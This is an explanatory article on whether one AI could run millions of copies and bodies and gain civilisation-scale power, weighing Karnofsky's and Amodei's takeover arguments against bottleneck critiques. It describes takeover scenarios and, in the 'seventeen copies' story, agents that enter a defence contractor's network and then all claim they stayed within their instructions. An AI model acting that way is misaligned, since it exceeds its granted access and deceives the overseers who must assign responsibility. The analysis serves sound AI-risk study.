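# Could one advanced AI run many bodies and data streams at once, and how much power would that give it?

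## One model, many running instances

A large language model is the kind of software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training one is expensive and produces a very large file of numbers. The developer can copy this file exactly and run it on as many computers as it can pay for, which is how one chatbot can answer a great many people at the same time. Some writers on AI argue that a single advanced AI could similarly operate thousands or millions of robot bodies, follow vast numbers of video feeds and conversations, and agree on plans with its own copies, and that this would give it the power of a civilisation. Others reply that bottlenecks would limit what more copies could achieve, or that many copies are a population rather than one agent.

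Much of this dispute depends on what the copies have in common while they run. An ordinary case is enough to introduce the terms.

### Two conversations at once

Suppose two people open the same chatbot at the same moment, one for help with a tenancy agreement and the other for help with a soup. Both conversations use the same **weights**, the numbers set in training that define the model, and these don't change during either conversation. The conversations differ in their **context**, the text, images and notes available to the model at a given moment. One context contains the agreement and the tenant's questions, and the other contains a list of vegetables.

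The model takes in and produces text in **tokens**, which are often short words or parts of words. For an image, a token may be a small patch. To write an answer, the model processes the context, produces one token, adds it to the context and starts again. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that each token comes from a separate computation. The hardware can therefore stop after any token, work on something else for a second or a month, and resume without changing the answer. The provider usually sends many people's requests through the weights in a single pass, which is called **batching**, but each request's context remains separate.

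Each of the two conversations is an **instance**, which is one running use of the weights with its own context. Instances that share their weights are **copies**. The tenant's instance has no access to the cook's conversation, even when both conversations belong to the same person. Shanahan imagines a user who objects that, a few minutes ago in another window, the chatbot claimed to feel happiness just as a human does. The instance could reasonably deny it, because nothing in its context records the remark. Some products now save notes from one conversation and load them into the same user's next one, but this does not share information between different users, such as the tenant and the cook.

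A copy can also include the original's memory. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that a computer can duplicate a program's memory state as perfectly as its code. Claude Code, a programming tool, can start a helper with a fresh context or what Anthropic calls a forked helper, which inherits the full conversation up to that point. The fork and the original then diverge as new material enters each context.

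Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, is the individual that a user talks to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers rejects both the abstract model and the hardware, and settles on a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a similar view, that the individual is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. The two views differ when a provider switches models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to one built for longer reasoning. Chalmers would count one individual that continues across the switch, while the 2026 paper's view implies two. An instance, as defined above, is close to the individual described in the 2026 paper.

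An **agent** is an instance that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. If the tenant asks the chatbot to find three lawyers and write to them, the instance produces a search request, ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the instance uses them to produce its next request. This loop continues until the task is done or something stops it. A robot could use the same loop, with camera images as input and movement commands as output.

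### Three arrangements behind one phrase

"One AI in many places" may refer to a central process that takes in everything, many isolated instances, or a team of agents under an **orchestrator**, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. These arrangements differ in what their parts share.

| Arrangement | Weights | Context | Memory while running | Goal |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
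| Central process | One set | One, with every stream in it | One | One |
| Isolated instances | The same | Separate | Nothing in common | Each serves its own user |
| Orchestrator and agents | The same or different | Separate | Messages, task lists, files | One task, split into parts |

The central process is the version most familiar from fiction. In the 2013 film *Her*, a man learns that Samantha, the AI he loves, is holding 8,316 other conversations at the same time and is in love with hundreds of other people. Shanahan observes that the script treats Samantha as at least partly integrated, because she can count her conversations and presumably could discuss one of them in another. Users of real chatbots reach only a single instance, never a system that oversees all the instances. A central process does exist on a small scale whenever one instance takes in several documents and images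 and uses them all to answer a question. The size of its context limits how much it can take in. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in November 2026, accepts 1 million tokens, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool*. Dividing those tokens among Samantha's 8,316 conversations would leave about 120 for each, or a few sentences.

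The tenant and the cook are using isolated instances. Their common weights give them the same general knowledge and habits, and probably the same blind spots, but nothing that happens in one instance reaches the others while they run. When a chatbot tells a user that their conversation will help it improve, the improvement can come only through later training. The developer might add the conversation to a future model's training data, or use the person's feedback to adjust the present model. Shanahan notes that neither happens quickly enough to affect the conversation in progress. Genewein and colleagues suggest a faster route that is possible in principle, in which instances of one model pool the corrections that training makes to the weights. Their contexts would still be separate, but they would no longer be isolated, because a lesson from one instance could spread to all of them.

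Orchestrated teams have moved from research into products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early design. A lead agent analyses the user's question, writes a plan, and saves it outside its context, because the context would be truncated if it grew past 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, each with its own context and part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether more research is needed, and another agent matches the claims in the final answer to their sources. In that version, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect them midway.

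Having the same weights and training did not give the subagents a division of labour. In early trials described in the same account, the lead agent gave them instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to specify an objective, an output format, suitable sources and the boundaries of each task. The agents in such a team also do not have to be copies of one model. In one configuration that Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on a larger model than its subagents, so it did not share their weights.

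Later products let the agents message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature, still experimental and off by default, in which a lead instance and its teammates keep separate contexts but share a task list, and each agent has a mailbox. A teammate that finishes one job can claim the next, and a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same job at once. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a similar arrangement, with named agents, a shared message board, and a verifier that checks their work.

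From outside, an orchestrated team can look very much like a central process, with one request, one answer and a single agent in charge. But the lead agent works from its subagents' reports, which lets the team cover far more material than one context could hold but can also lose important details. If a subagent leaves out a detail because it seemed unimportant, the lead agent may never learn of it, even if another subagent's findings would have shown why it mattered.

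### What the claim asserts

The claim that one AI could be in many places means that it could operate many bodies, follow many streams of data, and negotiate with its own copies. Each of these abilities requires something different from the underlying system.

Isolated instances can each describe what one of ten thousand cameras sees. But noticing that the van outside one building was outside another last week requires combining information from the two feeds, either in a common context or through a database or message that both instances can use. Genewein and colleagues expect that an advanced AI could in principle inhabit a huge range of robotic bodies, including large swarms spread over great distances, though they leave forecasts about robotics outside the scope of their work. Those bodies would need to communicate for some tasks, such as building a bridge together, but not for others,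 such as cleaning separate houses. Negotiation makes sense only between separate instances, so an AI that bargains with its copies is a different system from a perfectly unified one, in which a central process holds every fact and makes every decision.

It also matters whether a speaker means that one AI can run many instances at once or that running them gives it power. Chatbot providers already run great numbers of conversations side by side, so the first claim is true in its weaker sense. But the tenant's instance gains nothing from the cook's, and neither is pursuing a project that the other advances. For the number of instances to give an AI power, the results of their separate work have to be combined, serve a common end, and change something in the world. Evidence that hardware can carry a million instances doesn't show whether any of that would happen. An AI might also gain a good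 deal of influence from a few well-placed instances, in which case a low limit on their number would offer little reassurance.

### Breadth and depth

**Breadth** is work done in parallel, and **depth** is work in which each step needs the result of the one before. Genewein and colleagues use the same terms to describe how extra computing power can speed up an AI's processing, either by running more computations in parallel (breadth) or by running a sequence of computations faster (depth). Running extra copies of a model directly adds breadth.

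Running many copies of a model helps most when a task splits into independent parts. One of Anthropic's test questions asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, and the search for one company's board does not depend on the search for another's. Anthropic reports that a team of agents found the correct answers by dividing up the list, while a single agent, searching one item after another, failed. Extra copies help least with a long calculation in which every line uses the line above it, because no copy can start a line until the previous one is finished. Anthropic advises programmers to use a single session, or subagents that report to that session, rather than a team for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies.

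Most real tasks mix work that can be divided among copies with work that must be done in sequence, and the sequential part limits how much time extra copies can save. If a job has ninety hours of divisible work and ten hours of sequential work, one instance needs a hundred hours. With no time lost to coordination, a thousand copies need ten hours and about five minutes, and a million copies would save only those five minutes.

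### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level might take. A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it.

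Running more copies is most relevant to the collective form. Under Bostrom's definition, as given in the EA Forum's glossary, such a system's overall performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any existing cognitive system. A million isolated chatbot instances may produce more text in a day than any company could, but they do not obviously form such a system, because they do not interact. Bostrom did expect digital minds to have advantages as members of a collective. The summary lists unlimited duplication, goals that agree because the minds are duplicates, and, for some forms of AI, common memories. Present language models can clearly be duplicated, but they have common memories only where someone builds a channel for them, such as a task list or a message board. Copying alone does not establish whether duplicates would pursue the same goal, which is a question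 about their behaviour.

*Superintelligence 5* also compares the collective form with the speed form, mostly unfavorably. A collective needs a task that it can split, loses more to communication between its parts, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Human groups partly make up for these disadvantages because their members bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies with the same weights start with less of this diversity, although different instructions, contexts or further training could add some.

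Bostrom distinguished the tasks that each of the three forms can perform directly from those it can perform indirectly, and held that any one form could eventually produce the other two. For example, a large collective of AI researchers that was poor at some deep problem might still design a faster or better model to solve it.

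## The view that many copies would make one AI as powerful as a civilisation

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs that merely matched human ability could overpower humanity if they existed in enormous numbers and tried to do so. Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive who writes about AI risk, did not assume a machine far cleverer than any person, as many arguments about the danger of AI do.

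Other writers have made related arguments with different emphases. Put together, their case has five steps:

1. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.
2. When training ends, the developer still has the hardware, which can run a vast number of copies.
3. Each copy starts with everything the original learned, so it needs no upbringing.
4. Copies can pass on what they learn much faster than people can.
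5. A large enough population of copies, working together, could therefore outmatch humanity even if no single copy were cleverer than a person.

Karnofsky compares AI, which costs much more to train than to run, to ordinary software. Microsoft spent a great deal to develop Windows, but a customer can run it for very little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argue that AI can multiply quickly because copies need no upbringing. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that raising and training a new human takes decades, whereas a developer can "copy that same trained, 'adult' AI as many times as you want" at minimal expense. They conclude that an AI population could grow in minutes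 by as much as a human population grows in centuries. They also expect a million instances to be running soon after AI reaches the point where a million could take over.

The copies could be running within minutes only if the hardware for them already existed. Once that hardware was fully used, the population could grow only as fast as industry could build more computers, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The size of the first population therefore depends on how much hardware the developer has and how much each copy needs.

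### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky estimated that the computation used to train the first human-level AI could instead run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used biological comparisons, including the human brain, to estimate how much computation such an AI would need. The unit is the **FLOP**, a single arithmetic operation. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy would use 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The calculation is:

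copies = training computation ÷ (computation per second per copy × running time)

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) gives roughly 320 million copies for one year. Karnofsky points out that this would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

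The formula gives a total amount of running time, which a developer could divide in different ways. The same 10³⁰ FLOP would run 320 million copies for a year or about 1.3 billion for three months. The number that could run at once depends on how fast the hardware completed the training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs can now take three months or more. If a run of 10³⁰ FLOP took three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, provided that the machines did nothing else and worked as efficiently as in training.

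Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computation that Cotra's report gave as its central estimate, though his figure was well within the report's margin of error. The central estimate would reduce his 320 million copies to 32 million. But he also assumed that human-level AI would arrive fairly soon, around 2036. He says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would produce more copies, because the AI would arrive later and take more computation to train.

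He regarded several hundred million copies as a starting point. Copies that could do skilled work could earn money to buy more hardware, and they could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thought this could quickly lead to a population of billions.

### What a copy costs to run

The most contested figure in this estimate is the amount of computation needed to run one copy. Developers now train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every token of that reasoning takes additional computation. If the first human-level AI reached that level only by reasoning at great length, each copy could need hundreds of times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, and the same hardware could run only a small fraction of the several hundred million copies he estimated.

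One possible reply is that a developer could use a day's computation for either a thousand short attempts or one attempt a thousand times as long, whichever worked better. But if only the long attempt worked, the developer would have one slow expert rather than a population of a thousand.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much compute each one needs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI might automate work, puts the minimum compute for running AI on the hardest tasks at about 10²⁴ FLOP a year. This figure starts from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or around 3 × 10²² a year, and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is highly efficient. At 10²⁴ FLOP per copy, Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP would run 1 million copies for a year, about 300 times fewer than he estimated. *GATE* allows for an error of a factor of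 100 in either direction, so the number could be anywhere between 10,000 and 100 million.

Data on a real model push the estimate the other way. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP for each token. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that would take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would therefore take between about 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Karnofsky had allowed each copy almost 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, so GPT-5 needed less computation for a day's work than he assumed, even though it can reason at length.

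The table uses each figure for the compute needed to run an AI to calculate how many could run on Karnofsky's training budget and on the hardware that Epoch AI believes OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025, which could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The first three rows count copies that run around the clock, and the last row counts workers that each do the equivalent of eight hours of human work every day.

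| Running cost | Number for one year from 10³⁰ FLOP | Number at once on OpenAI's 2025 hardware |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (Karnofsky's assumption) | 320 million | 1.2 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (human brain) | 32 million | 120,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP per year (hardest tasks) | 1 million | 3,650 |
| GPT-5's tokens on software tasks | 570 million to 34 billion | 2.4 million to 24 million |

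The last row probably overstates the numbers for human-level AI. GPT-5 could not do everything that a skilled person can, so its costs apply only to the work it could do. A model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would also have used about 100,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4 (2023), and would probably be much larger than GPT-5. If each of its tokens cost 100 times as much as GPT-5's, the training budget would pay for about 6 million to 340 million workers for a year.

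Epoch AI's central estimate was 7 million digital workers on OpenAI's hardware, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The group reached it by combining the comparison based on software tasks with one based on the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person would think through about 240,000 tokens in a workday. GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day, which would equal the thinking of 80 million people if its tokens were worth as much as human ones, though the group doubted that they were.

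Chan and colleagues, some of whom are researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar calculation for AI research. They divided 10¹³ tokens a day by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models produced in research tasks of up to eight hours. This gave 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an AI with the skill of an expert would cost about as much to run as current models, which critics of Karnofsky's estimate dispute. If an expert-level AI needed 100 times as many tokens for a day's research, the estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers.

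For 2025 hardware, these figures support a weaker claim than Karnofsky's. Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but Epoch AI notes that the world's working population is still about a hundred times larger. A population of copies on the scale of humanity would need more hardware, less computing power per copy, or both.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, greater investment and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective supply of computation by about ten each year. If the trends of the past decade continued for another ten years, a developer could run 10 billion instances for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold each year even if investment stops growing. At that rate, the 300-fold difference between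 Karnofsky's running cost and the one in *GATE* would disappear in a little over four years. They add that the number of copies might grow more slowly, because more advanced AI could need much more computation and developers could use much of the new hardware for research.

### How copies could share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that copies of an AI can learn from each other much better than people can. He says that many identical agents can each study different data and pool their lessons by averaging the changes to their weights. A million new employees, by contrast, would each have to learn from their own mistakes or from hearing about other people's.

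All the copies begin with the same weights. Each one receives different data, and a training program calculates how its weights should change to fit those data. The program then averages the proposed changes and applies the average to every copy, so their weights are identical again. Suppose there are two copies and one of their weights is 0.50. If the program calculates an increase of 0.04 from one copy's data and a decrease of 0.02 from the other's, the average is an increase of 0.01, and both copies end up with 0.51. The program updates every other weight in the same way at the same time. This works only if the copies have the same structure, because otherwise a weight in one would have no counterpart in the other.

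People cannot share what they learn by averaging their connection strengths, as digital agents can, because no two brains have the same connections. A student has to learn by listening to a teacher or imitating one, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, a summary of one of his lectures, says that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while two digital agents can exchange a billion bits by averaging their weights, 10 million times as much. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton put the exchange at about a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections.

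These figures measure the size of the message, not how much the recipient learns from it. Two copies that read similar books will propose similar changes, which makes much of their exchange redundant. Averaging also weakens unusual lessons. If only one copy in 10,000 comes across some fact, its proposed change counts for one part in 10,000 of that round's average. Even so, the method works for training. Hinton credits it with letting chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini learn thousands of times more than any one person.

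The copies that people use, however, usually work with fixed weights. Hinton regards this as a weakness. In remarks quoted by Workday, a business software company, he said that present models lack "fast weights", the rapid changes in connections that a brain uses to store recent events. Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, among the practical limitations of current models. A million deployed copies can still send each other text, but this is the same slow channel that people use, even if a copy can read several books in seconds. Sharing what they learn through changes to their weights is faster, but it has to wait for later training.

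A copy may also learn less from recordings of another copy's experience than from its own. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that watching from outside is not always enough for learning to make decisions. For example, an AI might study records of a doctor who gives a certain drug only to the sickest patients. The records may show that patients who received the drug died more often, and the AI could wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful. If it could vary the treatment and observe the results, it could separate the drug's effect from the doctor's reasons for prescribing it. Thousands of copies studying the same records could all make the same mistake. Copies might avoid some of this problem if they acted for themselves and their developer then pooled the resulting weight changes.

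Many copies could therefore gain new skills quickly by sharing what they learn, but only if the system trains on their experience while they work or soon after. Epoch AI likewise argues that AI could acquire the skills it lacks very quickly if millions of digital workers could learn from real interactions and share the results.

### Which digital advantages depend on numbers

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which increase with more computation. Only some of them involve the number of copies.

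| Advantage | What it allows | Role of numbers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | None; one instance has it |
| Internal processing speed | Faster or more extensive reasoning | Numbers add breadth but not depth |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | None; one instance has it |
| Substrate independence | Moving to different hardware, possibly while running | Indirect; copies can use whatever suitable hardware is free |
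| Lossless replication | Copying, saving, stopping and restarting a system exactly | It produces the numbers |
| Sharing of experience | Replaying records or pooling weight changes | It needs several instances and can gain from more |

A single instance could therefore be far ahead of people in reading speed and memory without any copies. The argument from numbers is supported instead by replication and shared experience, which are most useful together. Genewein and colleagues describe an AI specialist that a developer trains on many simulated lifetimes of experience, copies in large numbers when there is demand, and later halts without losing anything. A human society that suddenly needed 100,000 more surgeons would have to wait more than a decade for them.

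Genewein and colleagues also mention N. Lawrence's argument that fast communication could have a drawback. People can take in and express very little information compared with what their brains process, and Lawrence thinks this forces them to form deep models of the world and useful abstractions. A digital system that communicates much faster might never need to develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give large models at least some grasp of human abstractions, but they are unsure whether this is enough.

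They say explicitly that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent. They expect many instances to form an organisation of digital workers that might, as a whole, be much more intelligent and capable than any of its members. Experiments are needed to find out whether groups of present-day agents show such gains.

### Numbers combined with speed and skill

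The best-known version of the argument relies on the copies' intelligence and speed as well as their number. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a possible future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself for days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies, which he says matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could take on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs.

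He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million such geniuses appear, thinking ten times as fast as anyone else. He thinks a competent adviser might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century. He also thinks the "country" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to try.

Speed makes this a stronger claim than Karnofsky's. One million instances at 50 times human speed would do as many hours of work as 50 million people, but they could also finish a long chain of dependent steps 50 times faster, which adding more people could not achieve. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, might slow them down. A cell culture that takes a week to grow will still take a week, no matter how many instances there are or how fast they run.

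Speed also explains why estimates of today's AI population can look very different. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, while Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's capacity was 7 million workers. If both figures were right, and nearly all of that capacity was in use, each instance was doing the work of about 35 people. That is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100, but both estimates are too rough to confirm it.

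Not everyone who makes these arguments thinks that large numbers are essential. Yudkowsky and Soares say "we don't put much weight on this analogy" between AI instances and the people of a civilisation, because they doubt that an instance will ever be very similar to an individual human. They expect AI to become dangerous mainly by becoming far more capable than people, and argue that it could easily obtain large numbers of instances if it needed them. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a way that allows for either greater capability or large numbers. Their definition requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They say that such a system might consist of millions of instances.

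Karnofsky's argument depends much more on numbers, and also on what the copies do. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He concludes that they could succeed, but he assumes that AI systems coordinate against humanity and leaves the reasons they might do so for later essays. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the many AIs running today do not all work together, although companies do run groups of agents in parallel when they want the best performance at any price. Even copies with a common aim might waste much of their effort. Chan and colleagues warn that additional AI researchers could duplicate each other's work or find that the most valuable research is difficult to divide.

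## The views that numbers add little power and that copies are not one agent

Duplicated work is only one reason to doubt that a large population of copies would be powerful. Some critics argue that an AI's power is limited mainly by outside processes, such as laboratory experiments, construction, regulatory approval and other people's decisions, which extra copies would do little to speed up. Others question whether the copies would amount to one AI at all, because instances with the same weights could still have different goals and beliefs. These arguments are independent, since a million copies could be fully united and still wait years for the results of a drug trial, or face no such delays but work against each other.

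### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and other technologies that transformed society gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's **capability**, which is roughly what it can do, from its **power**, which is how far it can change the world. People often merge the two under the word "intelligence". An instance might be capable of designing an excellent power station, but building one also requires land, permits, loans and contractors. Ten thousand more instances could produce more designs, but the applicant would still have to wait for the permit.

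A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long chain of causes between a more capable model and any effect on society. Developers build the model and then turn it into products. People have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool. A developer can release a better language model, and a company can build a better tool on it, long before most law firms agree to use the tool. A high test score can also be a poor guide to usefulness. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

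Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as an example of a persistent bottleneck. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient. In law and scientific research, competition can absorb the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many motions, the court has more to read and neither side is better off.

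Narayanan and Kapoor give the same answer to the idea that a population of AIs could improve its own design until nothing could stop it. Many of the limits on AI's power, they write, "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a better design would not remove them. The words in brackets make the claim partly a recommendation, because institutions can choose to keep some of the limits in place. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, also objects that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United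 States and China could push societies to clear the obstacles faster.

Much of their evidence concerns how quickly people choose to adopt AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. This is good evidence that access to a capability does not guarantee its use, but weaker evidence about agents that act without waiting for anyone to adopt them. The hostile AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would ignore planning rules, but they would still need people or robots to pour concrete and would have to wait for it to set. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for physical work, weaker for rules that an AI might ignore, and weakest for software, which an agent can write and run within hours.

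### Trials, approvals and management

In *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* (2022), a self-described non-specialist examined Karnofsky's argument by considering what useful work several hundred million human-level AIs would do in their first year. Karnofsky suggested scientific research, among other things. But research produces designs, and a design for a physical product earns little until someone has built prototypes, found components, run trials, won regulatory approval and persuaded customers to buy. The analysis puts the time from invention to market at around 10 to 15 years for medicines and several decades for energy technologies, though a phone app can take only weeks.

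If thinking takes up two years of a twelve-year drug project, an unlimited number of copies could remove only those two years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law when it applies to parallel computing. The copies could develop many drugs at once, but each drug would need its own patients, laboratory time and regulatory review. The analysis assumes that the first developer of human-level AI would have it to itself for only six months to two years, so rivals would have similar systems before most of the new products were ready. The developer could get some of the benefit sooner by borrowing money or selling shares on the strength of its inventions.

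A sudden increase in staff also creates a management problem. The analysis uses the example of a manager at a commodity trading firm who receives a hundred, a thousand or a million new workers. A thousand robot miners, or a million drones watching a city, might be relatively easy to direct, but a thousand office workers need job descriptions, a hierarchy and a sensible order of work, or they get in each other's way. Management seems a less serious obstacle than clinical trials, because AIs could do much of the managing. The analysis acknowledges this, and adds that research may be easier to divide than other office work and that organisations would have had years to practise with weaker systems.

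The author still finds an AI takeover plausible, and denies only that vast numbers of copies are critical to one. The author expects intense competition between the United States and China, in which governments might use AI for weapons, surveillance and mining, and build research sites with their own power supplies and protection against missiles. If the AIs in such a site turned against their operators, the defences against foreign attack would also protect the AIs. A modest number of copies there could be more dangerous than a huge number doing office work on servers that their owners could switch off.

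### When more thinking does not help

Even purely intellectual work may gain little from a million copies if they all think alike. Copies given the same question and documents differ only through chance in how they generate their answers, so a mistaken belief acquired in training is likely to appear in most of them. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, a standard statistical formula implies that averaging a million copies' answers improves accuracy only about as much as averaging two independent answers.

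Some problems also have a ceiling that no amount of thought can raise. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this idea to **chaotic systems**, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. If the error in a forecast doubles at regular intervals, the forecast stays useful for:

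useful time = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error)

Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by only one doubling time. If errors doubled every day, measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days. More copies could process the measurements faster but would not make the instruments more precise, and quantum physics limits how precise any instrument can be.

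Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a related conclusion without relying on chaos. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because simple tools already let a good team extract almost all the predictive information in the data.

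Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that an agent can steer a system without predicting it far ahead. A skilled pinball player cannot calculate the ball's whole path, but can keep it where the flippers will reach it. One reader imagined an AI equal to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies, and argued that it would far surpass humanity without knowing everything. Another pointed out that an agent must keep intervening to steer a chaotic system, because the system stops following the plan once the agent loses contact with it. Many sensors and bodies would help an AI do this, since it could notice and correct deviations in many places at once. Limits on prediction are therefore a better argument against an all-knowing planner than against an AI that is present everywhere.

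### Seventeen copies and one home network

The argument that copies are a population begins with where their goals come from. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, trace three influences on an AI agent's goals to training: the data, the examples and rewards meant to give the model good values, and the rewards for solving problems correctly. The others are the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment in which the agent works. Copies of one model share their training, but these other influences can differ. One copy might bargain for the buyer of a house while another represents the seller. They would seek different prices, and they might hold different beliefs about the condition of the roof because they had read different surveys.

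The copies might also stop being identical. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* notes that a developer could give different groups of AIs slightly different training. If future models keep learning while they work, their weights could drift further apart the longer they are in use.

Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to ask whether seventeen copies of an AI agent are one agent or seventeen. A user lets the agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model. Small, cheap models examine nearby routers, and the user's home assistant coordinates with the rest. Three months later, FBI agents arrive and explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, which some AI had entered with default credentials. The small models no longer exist, and the remaining systems all say they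 stayed within their instructions.

They treat this as a practical question, because a penalty can discourage an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. They compare the copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will have no effect on Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her property so that no court could take it. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one agent in the second, even though their bodies and upbringing are the same in both.

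### Four ways to count

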